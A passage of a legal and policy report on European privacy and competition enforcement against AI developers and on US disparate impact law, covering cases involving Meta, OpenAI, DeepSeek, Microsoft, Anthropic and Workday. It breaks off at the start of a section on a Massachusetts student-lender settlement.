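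Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better way for users to object, measures to remove identifying details from the data and filters on what the model could produce. The Cross-Border Data Forum says these conditions bore little resemblance to Meta's original plan. Meta now trains on Europeans' posts unless they object, so critics could say it got what it wanted in the end. But it lost nearly a year, during which competitors released new models, and no Irish fine over generative AI has harmed a developer to a comparable degree.

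Ireland's Data Protection Commission routinely does this sort of work, which it calls "supervision". In September 2026 it published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a report on its contacts with companies over AI from 2021 to 2025. The report covers the commission's recommendations on matters such as legal basis, children and the right to object, as well as what it does when it finds evidence of a violation. Because none of this work shows up as a fine, ranking authorities by fines understates what Ireland does. The work is also difficult for outsiders to judge, because they often never see a company's original plan and so cannot tell how much the commission changed it.

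Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took a blunter approach in January 2025, when it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data after the company failed to engage with its questions about the GDPR. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the ban was still in force in March 2026 and has effectively kept DeepSeek out of the Italian market. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek doesn't seem to have changed its product to get back in. Such an order puts pressure on a developer only if it wants the market more than it dislikes the conditions for returning.

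### Has any fine over generative AI survived?

The subtitle of the Cross-Border Data Forum's article about the Rome judgment summarizes the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That is correct for the period the article addresses, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to March 2023, because only one authority fined OpenAI for that period and the fine no longer stands. As a statement about all generative AI, it is wrong or at least unproven.

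The Garante has fined two makers of companion chatbots. In February 2023 it issued an emergency order against Luka, the American company behind Replika, some weeks before it issued one against OpenAI. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million, partly because the company had not identified a legal basis for using people's data and had no effective age check. In July 2026 it fined Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, €158,000. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that the company had told users too little, assessed the risks late and protected minors inadequately. Character Technologies had also been late to appoint a representative in the EU.

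No court is known to have annulled either fine, though Luka or Character Technologies may have appealed. The Rome judgment would probably not help them, because under its reasoning a company has to acquire an EU establishment before the authority's final decision, and the Garante has already decided both cases.

| Company | Action | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Luka (Replika) | Italian emergency order, February 2023 | Followed by a fine |
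| OpenAI | Italian emergency order, March 2023 | Product changes within weeks |
| Meta | Irish talks, June 2024 | Training paused for nearly a year, then resumed with changes |
| X | Irish court application, August 2024 | X gave up the disputed data in about a month |
| OpenAI | Italian fine of €15 million, November 2024 | Annulled in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Italian ban, January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 |
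| X | Irish inquiry into training, April 2025 | No known decision |
| Luka (Replika) | Italian fine of €5 million, 2025 | No known annulment |
| X | Irish inquiry into sexualized images, February 2026 | No known decision |
| Character Technologies | Italian fine of €158,000, July 2026 | No known annulment |
| X | Irish request, November 2026 | Training on third-party data suspended |

No European privacy fine over generative AI stands against a company that builds the largest models. The two fines that may still stand total €5,158,000, and both were imposed on relatively small companies. Clearview's fines are not included because its product is facial recognition, not generative AI.

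### Why quick orders have cost developers more than fines

On this record, fast interventions have constrained developers considerably more than fines have. The expected-cost formula helps explain this, because many European fines have been overturned or delayed on appeal or gone uncollected, whereas a ban or pause causes losses from the first day. OpenAI lost its Italian users before any court had reviewed the case, and even a successful appeal could not restore the year Meta lost. Delay also harms developers more than most companies, since a model may be out of date before an authority has finished drafting its decision.

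Quick interventions may owe some of their success to the threat of fines. Under the GDPR, a fine can reach 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, and Meta and X may have given way quickly to avoid one. In a survey by noyb, 67.4% of data protection professionals said that a fine against their own company would push its decision-makers toward compliance, and 61.5% said that fines against other organizations would influence their company. noyb campaigns for more fines, and these professionals may overestimate how much their employers care about compliance, but the pulp and paper mills also responded more to fines than to non-monetary sanctions. If Europe's courts keep annulling large fines, companies may become less willing to agree to pauses.

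Quick interventions also leave the law unsettled. After the Italian ban, the Meta pause and the X undertaking, there is still no court ruling on whether OpenAI, Meta or X had a legal basis for training on Europeans' data. A new developer can learn from these cases which notices and opt-outs are likely to satisfy an authority for now, but not whether the training itself is lawful. An authority with different leaders could take a stricter view.

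The one-stop-shop also limits the quick method. Italy could ban ChatGPT in 2023 because OpenAI had no lead authority. Now that OpenAI has one, the Garante can act alone against its cross-border processing only in exceptional cases, mainly through urgent measures that last up to three months. For OpenAI, Meta and X, the Irish authority is the first to decide whether to order a longer pause.

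## What competition authorities have done about AI partnerships and platforms

Competition law applies to AI companies mainly in two ways. Authorities can review mergers and partnerships that may weaken competition, and they can act against a company that abuses its existing market power. Neither is likely to affect a developer that has signed no large deal and dominates no market.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) must establish jurisdiction over a deal before it can decide whether the deal is likely to lessen competition substantially. One company must have gained control of the other, through outright ownership, the power to determine its commercial policy (de facto control) or the power to influence that policy (material influence). Moving from a lower level of control to a higher one also counts. The target must also have enough turnover in the UK, or the two companies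 must together supply at least 25% of a product or service there. The turnover threshold was £70 million until the end of 2024. The CMA has four months to act after the deal closes or after it learns the material facts, whichever is later.

An abuse case in the EU requires neither a deal nor a minimum turnover. The authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it, and show that its conduct harms competition without a good justification. Dominance by itself is lawful. American law has a similar division between the Clayton Act, which covers acquisitions, and the Sherman Act, which forbids companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by shutting out rivals.

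### Five British reviews

Between December 2023 and March 2025, the CMA looked at five deals between large technology companies and AI developers. It blocked none of them and sent none to an in-depth investigation.

| Deal | CMA invited comments | CMA decided | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | April 2024 | May 2024 | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | April 2024 | September 2024 | Jurisdiction, but cleared |
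| Amazon and Anthropic | April 2024 | September 2024 | No jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic | July 2024 | November 2024 | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | December 2023 | March 2025 | No jurisdiction |

Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and obtained a right to advise it on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*, the authority did not have to decide whether this amounted to material influence, because the partnership met neither threshold for merger review. Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million, and the two companies did not reach a 25% share of supply of any goods or services. Google also held a stake in Anthropic, but without votes or a board seat. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) concludes that Google had no material influence, and Anthropic's turnover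 was again too low to meet the threshold.

Microsoft's deal with Inflection tested whether a company can avoid merger control by hiring people instead of buying their employer. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's staff, including two founders, and licensed its technology. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* treats the team and its know-how as a business that Microsoft had acquired, and adds that acquiring a team alone may be enough. To reach the 25% share of supply it needed for jurisdiction, the CMA counted UK visits to chatbot websites and treated ChatGPT as one of Microsoft's products, because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. It then cleared the deal because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had very few users and competitors could easily have copied its features.

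The CMA's OpenAI review took 15 months. It began after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and reinstated him within days with Microsoft's support. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI and had long been its only supplier of computing power. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI's policy to determining it.

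The evidence on whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI was mixed. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) reports that Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal less than an hour before the public did. Microsoft then helped Altman by hiring him and offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, but most of the staff had also threatened to resign. OpenAI first told the CMA that Microsoft lacked even material influence, but later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. The CMA found a high degree of influence but no control, because OpenAI had found other investors, made deals with third parties and gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. It stressed that the partnership might still raise competition concerns.

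The CMA would have had jurisdiction over Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI if Microsoft had acquired material influence over OpenAI recently. But Microsoft had had that influence since 2019, and the four-month limit for review had long passed. The CMA therefore could not review the partnership, even though its finding of material influence had helped it claim jurisdiction over Inflection.

The CMA had twice decided not to investigate Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. In 2019 it saw no reason to, since OpenAI was selling nothing in the UK, and an inquiry would probably have failed for the same reason. In February 2023 Microsoft sent it a briefing note about its new agreement with OpenAI, and the CMA decided that Microsoft's influence hadn't changed. The statute is badly suited to such investments because a large company can acquire influence over a start-up before the start-up sells anything,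 and the deadline for an inquiry has passed by the time the start-up matters to competition.

### Whether Britain's push for growth changed the results

On January 21, 2025, six weeks before the OpenAI decision, the British government replaced the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. The UK government's *Former Amazon boss named interim chair of CMA* (2025) presents the departure as a resignation. Retail Week reported that ministers had forced him out because they thought the authority paid too little attention to growth. In an interview cited by the law firm Willkie, the finance minister suggested that Bokkerink did not fully support the government's aims and strategy. In a parting statement, Bokkerink warned about competition authorities becoming vulnerable to "short-term expediency or vested interests".

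TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reported that critics suspected this pressure had influenced the outcome, and noted that the CMA announced its decision a day after formally launching the inquiry. The short formal stage is weak evidence of this, because the CMA does most of its work before the formal launch and had also decided the Mistral case in a day, in May 2024, before this government took office.

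The dates of the other reviews also make politics an unlikely explanation. The CMA had finished four of the five before Bokkerink left, and Anthropic's British sales would have been too small under any chair. The government did not issue its new instructions to the CMA until May 2025, after all five decisions.

The OpenAI case is harder to judge because, on the day the government replaced the CMA's chair, Microsoft announced that it was loosening its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power. The CMA relied particularly on that change when it found that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The change was real and legally relevant, so there is a good non-political explanation for the decision. But if the CMA had decided in the summer of 2024, OpenAI would have been much more dependent on Microsoft. The slow review probably helped Microsoft, whether or not anyone at the CMA intended it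 to.

The law also gave the CMA some discretion over which product or service to use for the 25% test, and its choice in the Inflection case was imaginative. In Google's case, it noted that Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading models, but did not need to decide whether this met the test. An authority determined to review the Anthropic investments might have argued harder about market shares, though it would still have had to prove influence.

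Enforcement priorities may matter more for the next set of deals. The UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025) asks the CMA to favor growth and investment wherever it has discretion over which cases to open, and to consider whether foreign authorities are already dealing with a problem. This gives the CMA a reason to leave American AI deals to American authorities. The steer isn't binding, as Greenberg Traurig's *UK Government's 2025 Strategic Priorities for the CMA* points out, but the chair may follow it anyway because he saw the government push out his predecessor.

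The CMA opened fewer initial merger investigations in the financial year covering most of 2025 than in any other year under the present regime, according to Macfarlanes' *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*. The government made Gurr's appointment as chair permanent in February 2026. The CMA had planned a digital markets unit of 200 people, but the unit had shrunk to 62.

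Meanwhile, Parliament has expanded the CMA's power to review mergers. Since January 2025 the CMA can also review a deal in which one company has at least a 33% share of some British market and more than £350 million in UK turnover, even if the other company has little more than a connection with the UK. The CMA might now be able to review an investment like Amazon's, which fell outside its jurisdiction in 2024, provided that the deal gave the investor material influence. The CMA can therefore review more AI deals than before, but it has become less inclined to use its powers.

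### The American study of AI partnerships

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to provide information about their three partnerships, using the Section 6(b) study power it later used for companion chatbots. The FTC said the partnerships involved more than $20 billion in investment. Its staff published their findings a year later, three days before the change of administration.

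FTC staff described how a cloud company's investment can tie a developer to it. The developer spends much of the money on the investor's cloud services and adapts its software to the investor's chips, which makes switching to another provider expensive. *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025) reported that the investors had also obtained, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to control some decisions and to exclude other firms. The staff thought the partnerships might make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other firms to get, according to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025). The partnerships might also give the investors sensitive information about their competitors.

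The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) states on its title page that it does not assess whether anyone broke the law. Andrew Ferguson supported its release only in part (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2025) and became FTC chairman three days later. The FTC does not appear to have charged any of the five companies in the report over these partnerships since.

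Statutory thresholds explain the British results, but they can't explain why the FTC brought no case. The Clayton Act covers share purchases that fall short of control, unless they are made solely for investment, and it sets no minimum turnover for the target. The FTC could therefore have challenged the stakes in Anthropic that the CMA could not review. But it would have had to prove that they were likely to reduce competition, and the companies can reasonably argue that OpenAI and Anthropic might never have become strong competitors to Google's models without the cloud companies' money and chips. The FTC's leaders may have lacked the will to bring a case, but they may also have expected to lose it.

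American agencies have also investigated individual companies. In June 2024 they reportedly agreed that the Justice Department would investigate Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, and the FTC would investigate Microsoft and OpenAI. The FTC then began a broader investigation of Microsoft that covered cloud computing, software licensing and AI. It continued that investigation under Ferguson, which is some evidence that the new leadership did not simply abandon competition cases against large AI companies. These inquiries do not appear to have led to an antitrust complaint, and neither agency has announced closing its inquiries.

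### Google's French fine

The French competition authority dealt with AI training as part of an older dispute over news. In 2019 France gave publishers a right to payment when online platforms reuse their articles. Google declined to pay for the excerpts in its search results, and in April 2020 the authority ordered it to negotiate with publishers while an abuse investigation continued. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for disobeying that order. In 2022 Google made binding commitments about how it would negotiate, and in March 2024 the authority fined it another €250 million for breaking several of them.

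Part of the 2024 fine concerned Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini. Google had used publishers' articles to train the underlying model without telling the publishers or the authority. Until September 2023, publishers also had no technical way to keep their articles out of Bard without affecting how those articles appeared in Google's other services.

The authority did not decide whether Google had to pay publishers for using their articles in training. It only had to show that Google had broken its promise to negotiate openly, and Google agreed not to contest the facts. This helps explain why the fine came only eight months after Google launched Bard in France.

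The authority chose to examine Bard, but it could do so only because Google had a dominant search engine and had made commitments. A start-up with neither could not have received this fine for training a model on the same articles. The €250 million also covered several breaches unrelated to AI, so it is a poor guide to what French competition law costs a developer for training on news.

### Meta's terms for rival chatbots

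Meta's WhatsApp lets businesses connect their own systems to the app to exchange messages with customers. Until 2026, this allowed people to talk to ChatGPT and smaller assistants such as Luzia through WhatsApp. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants from this service starting January 15, 2026, leaving only its own assistant, Meta AI.

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, acted first. In July 2025 it began investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It extended the case to the new terms in November, and in December, before the ban took effect, it ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy. The European Commission also opened an investigation in December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area, and extended it to Italy in April 2026, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

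Both authorities used interim measures, which are temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues. Under EU law, the Commission must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. This standard of proof is lower than the one for a final decision.

The European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) describes the apparent violation as Meta's refusal to let rivals use a service that it had built for others and previously opened to them. The Commission considered that WhatsApp had, at first sight, been dominant in consumer messaging since at least January 2023. The case was urgent because the AI market was moving quickly. If people got used to Meta AI while its rivals were missing from WhatsApp, a ruling several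 years later might not bring those rivals back.

Meta tried to avoid the order by readmitting rival assistants for a fee in March 2026, after the Commission had sent it formal objections. Ribera (2026) said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. If the fee were five cents a message, for example, a user who received 20 answers a day would cost a chatbot company about €30 a month, more than many subscribers pay.

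On June 9 the Commission gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys the order, the Commission can fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties.

Meta objected that the Commission was letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid service for free (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because OpenAI can afford to pay and terms written for shops and airlines may not suit chatbots that talk to people all day. But the order requires only what Meta was offering voluntarily a few months earlier. The Commission also rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban (MLex, *Meta's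 interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*).

Meta appealed the EU's interim antitrust order on WhatsApp to the EU's General Court in August (Ferrari and Hirst, 2026, *Meta appeals EU interim antitrust order targeting WhatsApp*). The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it, so Meta can't delay complying simply by litigating, whereas companies can delay paying Irish privacy fines that way.

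The WhatsApp order is good evidence that enforcement choices matter, because the legal test stayed the same while the Commission became more willing to risk using its power to order interim measures. It has had this power in its present form since 2004 and had used it only once before, in 2019, against the chipmaker Broadcom. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* suggests that the Commission was discouraged after a court suspended its 2001 order requiring the data company IMS Health to license its system for organizing pharmaceutical sales data. Ribera, who is in charge of EU competition policy, said that slow action in past technology cases might have let dominant companies become too entrenched to challenge, and promised to use interim measures again in similar circumstances.

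The case was also unusually suitable for enforcement because the Commission could restore an earlier situation without designing a new product or setting a price, and several rivals had complained. Those rivals could not have forced the Commission to act, since it has been free since *Automec* to reject complaints it considers a low priority. A messaging app with few users could have imposed the same ban legally because it would not have been dominant. Meta's legal exposure therefore depended on both its market position and the Commission's willingness to act quickly. The order helped other AI developers, including OpenAI, which gained free access to WhatsApp's users.

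### DeepSeek's warnings

The AGCM enforces consumer law as well as competition law, and a consumer case does not require market power. In June 2025 it opened a consumer case against the Chinese company DeepSeek for allegedly failing to warn users clearly and immediately enough that its chatbot could invent facts. DeepSeek offered to improve its warnings. The AGCM made those commitments binding and closed the case in January 2026 without a fine or a finding that DeepSeek had broken the law.

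Like many of the FTC's consumer cases, the DeepSeek case was easy to investigate because officials could open the app and read what it showed users. The WhatsApp case required them to define a market and predict how it would develop. Yet the AGCM issued its interim order against Meta within weeks of extending that case, and took about half a year to settle with DeepSeek. The difference in speed reflects urgency more than difficulty, since Meta's ban was due to start on a set date and DeepSeek's chatbot was already in use.

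All chatbots invent facts, so the AGCM could have chosen other targets. DeepSeek's best-known competitors already displayed a short warning beside the conversation, which is a reasonable ground for treating them differently. DeepSeek had also become famous only months earlier, and the Italian data protection authority had already ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The AGCM may have chosen it because its warnings were worse, because it was in the news, or both. A developer without a dominant product is much more likely to face a consumer case of this kind than an abuse case, though DeepSeek had to do little more than rewrite its warnings.

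## How discrimination law lost and kept its enforcers

In 2025 the US federal government largely stopped enforcing disparate impact law, the part of discrimination law that matters most for algorithms, but Congress left the main statutes unchanged. This is close to a natural experiment on whether enforcement choices decide a developer's legal exposure. Workday, which sells hiring software, faces a larger discrimination case today than it did before the federal change, although companies like it should now have little to fear from those statutes if enforcement choices decide their exposure.

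### Unequal results without intent

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high school diploma and passing scores on two tests for its better jobs. Black workers met these requirements much less often than white workers, and the company couldn't show that the requirements were related to job performance. The Court held that good intentions didn't excuse such requirements.

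A model trained on past hiring can reproduce a bias that nobody at the developer or the employer wanted or even knew about, so a lawyer who has to prove intent will usually lose. If the law instead asks for proof of unequal results, the lawyer can start by counting how many applicants from each group were hired.

In 1978 the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule, a rough test for disparate impact. It compares the share of each group that gets through a selection process. If one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

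Suppose 500 men and 300 women apply for jobs at a call center, and its screening software advances 200 of the men and 84 of the women.

Men: 200 / 500 = 40%

Women: 84 / 300 = 28%

Ratio: 28% / 40% = 70%

The ratio is below 80%, so the software fails. It would have passed if it had advanced 96 women instead of 84. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand times.

The rule works badly with very small and very large numbers. If four of ten men and three of ten women advance, the ratio is 75%, which fails the rule even though the difference is one applicant. If a vendor's software screens 100,000 men and 100,000 women across many employers and advances 40% of the men and 38% of the women, the ratio is 95%, which easily passes. Yet 2,000 fewer women get an interview, and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance,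 which matters more for a developer with thousands of customers than for one call center.

An employer that fails the test can still use the business necessity defense, though the applicant can answer that the employer refused a less discriminatory alternative that would have worked as well.

### Federal action before 2025

The best-known federal case about AI in hiring, the EEOC's suit against iTutorGroup, had little to do with AI. The company hired Americans to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that its application software automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, including more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant found out when she reapplied with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. In 2023, iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle.

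The software iTutorGroup used rejected everyone above a certain age, which requires no machine learning, although Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes it as AI-powered. The discrimination was also intentional, since somebody chose the age limits, so the federal retreat from disparate impact would not have protected the company.

In 2022, the Justice Department alleged that Meta's algorithms for deciding which Facebook users saw housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics. It claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact. Meta agreed to stop using one advertising tool and to build a system to reduce the disparities in who saw the ads. This engineering work was a greater burden on Meta than the civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed.

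The EEOC mostly gave advice. In 2022 it published guidance on AI tools and disability, and in May 2023, a month after the joint statement on automated systems, it explained how to apply the four-fifths rule to hiring software. It warned employers that they could be liable for a tool someone else designed. It also filed a brief supporting Derek Mobley's argument that Workday could be liable. But the agency does not appear to have sued any supplier of hiring software over disparate impact, so the later reversal removed less federal enforcement against developers than it might seem.

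### The federal retreat

On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against disparate impact liability. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), he directed all agencies to deprioritize enforcing laws that include it and to reassess pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that relied on it. He also told the attorney general to repeal or amend the regulations that applied it to federally funded programs.

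The EEOC followed with an internal memo, which Jackson Lewis' *EEOC Halt Investigations Disparate Impact Claims* dates to September 15. Staff had until the end of the month to close charges that rested solely on disparate impact, and until October 31 to send the workers letters permitting them to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The agency's leaders could approve limited exceptions, as Paretti notes in *EEOC to Close Investigations of Disparate Impact Discrimination*.

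A worker then had 90 days to file in federal court. Someone who received the letter on October 31 had until January 29, 2026, to find a lawyer willing to take a statistical case without the agency's investigation. Workers who already had lawyers may have benefited, since they could go to court sooner.

The EEOC also withdrew its 2022 guidance on AI and disability and eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labor economists, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). These job cuts may outlast the memo, because a new chair could cancel the memo in a day but would then need people who can analyze a million job applications. Workers also generally have only 180 or 300 days, depending on the state, to file a charge with the EEOC, so a later administration can't revive four years of neglected complaints as easily as the FTC can seek a civil penalty for an old violation.

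### Changes of priority and changes of law

Neither an executive order nor an EEOC memo can repeal Title VII, so an employer whose software has an unjustified disparate impact still breaks the law. But in some fields, disparate impact liability rests on a regulation rather than a statute's text, and there an agency can change the law as well as its enforcement priorities.

| Field | Source of disparate impact law | Federal change | Who can still sue |
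| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | Title VII, as Congress amended it in 1991 | EEOC closed its pending charges in 2025 | Workers and applicants |
| Housing | Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court read it in 2015 | Housing department proposed in January 2026 to remove its regulation | Tenants, buyers and housing groups |
| Credit | Mainly a regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act | CFPB proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from it | Borrowers, with a weaker claim if the regulation goes |
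| Federally funded programs | Regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Justice Department repealed its own in December 2025 | No private person, since a 2001 Supreme Court decision |

In housing, a court can apply the statute without the regulation, though plaintiffs lose a detailed account of what they must prove. The Supreme Court has never decided, however, whether the credit statute itself covers disparate impact, so a lender's exposure under federal law may fall substantially if the CFPB removes that theory from its regulation.

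Discrimination law depends most clearly on government enforcement in federally funded programs. If a hospital that takes federal money uses software that unintentionally gives Black patients lower priority for treatment, the patients can't sue under the Title VI regulations. Only the government can enforce those regulations, so its decision to stop removes the risk of liability under them. In employment, applicants can still sue despite the same decision.

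### Merit, certainty and the case against the change

Trump's main argument was about merit. The order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, states that equal treatment "guarantees equality of opportunity, not equal outcomes" and that the law should treat people as individuals rather than members of a group. On this view, a company that gives everyone the same honest test does nothing wrong, even if one group does worse on it.

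The administration also argued that fear of disparate impact claims pushes employers to balance their results by race. This does happen. In 2004, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough, and the Supreme Court later held that the city had discriminated against the white and Hispanic firefighters who had earned promotion. A developer can face the same problem, because Title VII doesn't let it leave an unjustified gap alone but also forbids closing the gap by adjusting test scores by race or sex, such as by adding five points to every woman's score.

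Another argument for the change is that it would give developers more legal certainty. A tool sold to thousands of employers may pass the four-fifths test at a bank and fail it at a warehouse because the applicants differ. The developer can't know the results before its customers use the tool, and almost any useful criterion will favor some group somewhere.

Disparate impact law already answers part of the argument about merit, because an employer may keep a test that measures what the job requires. Duke Power lost because its requirements didn't measure that. Taft's *Executive Order 14281* also uses a diploma requirement to explain the theory, and the example shows that equal treatment doesn't guarantee selection on merit, since an employer can apply an irrelevant criterion consistently to everyone. Hiring models are prone to using irrelevant criteria because they pick up whatever distinguished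 past employees, whether or not it made them good at their work. A developer can often reduce a gap between groups lawfully by removing such a criterion, without adjusting anyone's score on the basis of race or sex.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order* objects that the order pushes agencies to drop pending cases and to ask courts to lift consent decrees and injunctions the agencies have already won. Lifting these would release companies from duties they had accepted or a judge had imposed.

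The administration's argument from legal certainty is the weakest of its three arguments as long as the statutes remain in force. Developers still face the same liability to private plaintiffs, but now without EEOC guidance on how to avoid it, and a different president could resume federal enforcement. Supporters of the order seem aware of its limits. The National Association of Scholars' *Trump Administration Ends Federal Disparate-Impact Theory Use* called the order very consequential "if it could be fully implemented". Full legal certainty would require Congress to amend Title VII.

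### Applicants against Workday

Derek Mobley's lawsuit over his rejected job applications tests how much private plaintiffs can do without the government. He alleges that he applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. He sued the software supplier rather than the employers, so he first had to show that employment law covers a company that was not offering him a job.

His answer was the agency theory. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. If an employer hands one of its traditional functions, such as rejecting applicants, to an outside firm, that firm can be directly liable for how it performs the function. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, federal judge Lin (2024) accepted the theory and saw nothing in the statutes that distinguished a human agent from an automated one.

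Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor designs its software to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer conceded that nobody could sue those employers for intentional discrimination unless they knew, so it appeared that nobody would be liable without the agency theory.

She also limited the theory. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and discards everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Makers of general-purpose chatbots would presumably argue that their products resemble the spreadsheet, but that would be harder to argue if they sold an AI agent that ranked candidates by itself. Lin dismissed the claims that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case now depends on disparate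 impact, a theory federal agencies have abandoned.

In May 2025, less than a month after the executive order, Lin provisionally let the age claims proceed as a collective action, which people have to opt into. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a job posting and an application and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday objected that the collective might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that the alleged scale of the discrimination was no reason to leave its victims uninformed.

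In June 2026 Lin also allowed claims against Workday under California's discrimination law by people who live elsewhere and applied for jobs outside the state, as Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports. She did so because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. A developer based in California may therefore face state claims over software it sells across the country, whatever federal agencies do.

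In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes. They cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

Workday replied on November 10 by opposing the classes and asking Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's filings. Workday maintains that the employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Only 112 of the employers they applied to had turned on a disputed feature, while nearly 500 had not. The applicants described the same rejections and silence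 from both groups.

This last point undermines the applicants' personal accounts, because the software can't have caused a rejection by an employer that had the features switched off. But it doesn't show that the software is fair. Testing that would require comparing how the software scored older and younger applicants, which the plaintiffs' expert has not done because the data they obtained from Workday contain no ages. This is a serious gap after almost four years of litigation, because a plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused the disparity.

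The EEOC could have made a difference here. It can demand records from employers before suing, it once had more statisticians to analyze them than it does now, and since a 1980 Supreme Court decision it has been able to sue on behalf of a group without certifying a class. Private lawyers have to win certification first, and the certification hearing in this case is set for March 9, 2027. If Lin denies certification, most applicants will drop out, because few people will pay for a statistical expert to contest one lost job.

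Much of the case could also depend on how courts read the federal age statute. Workday argues that it allows disparate impact claims by employees but not by job applicants, and two federal appeals courts have read it that way, according to HR Dive. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the question to the Ninth Circuit before the case ended, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. If the Ninth Circuit eventually sides with Workday, the federal age claims of all 15,000 will fail, though race and disability claims could continue.

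No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, but the company's legal exposure rose while federal enforcement fell. That is hard to reconcile with the view that agencies' priorities decide everything. Seyfarth expects AI vendors' liability to expand significantly under the theory that they can act as employers' agents. The EEOC's support for that theory in 2024 may have helped the plaintiffs, but Judge Lin could rely on the statutes and earlier court decisions, which the EEOC can't withdraw.

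### Massachusetts and the student lender

A state can also enforce disparate impact law after federal agencies stop. In July 2025, less than three months after the executive order, Massachusetts attorney general Andrea Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, which makes and refinances student loans.

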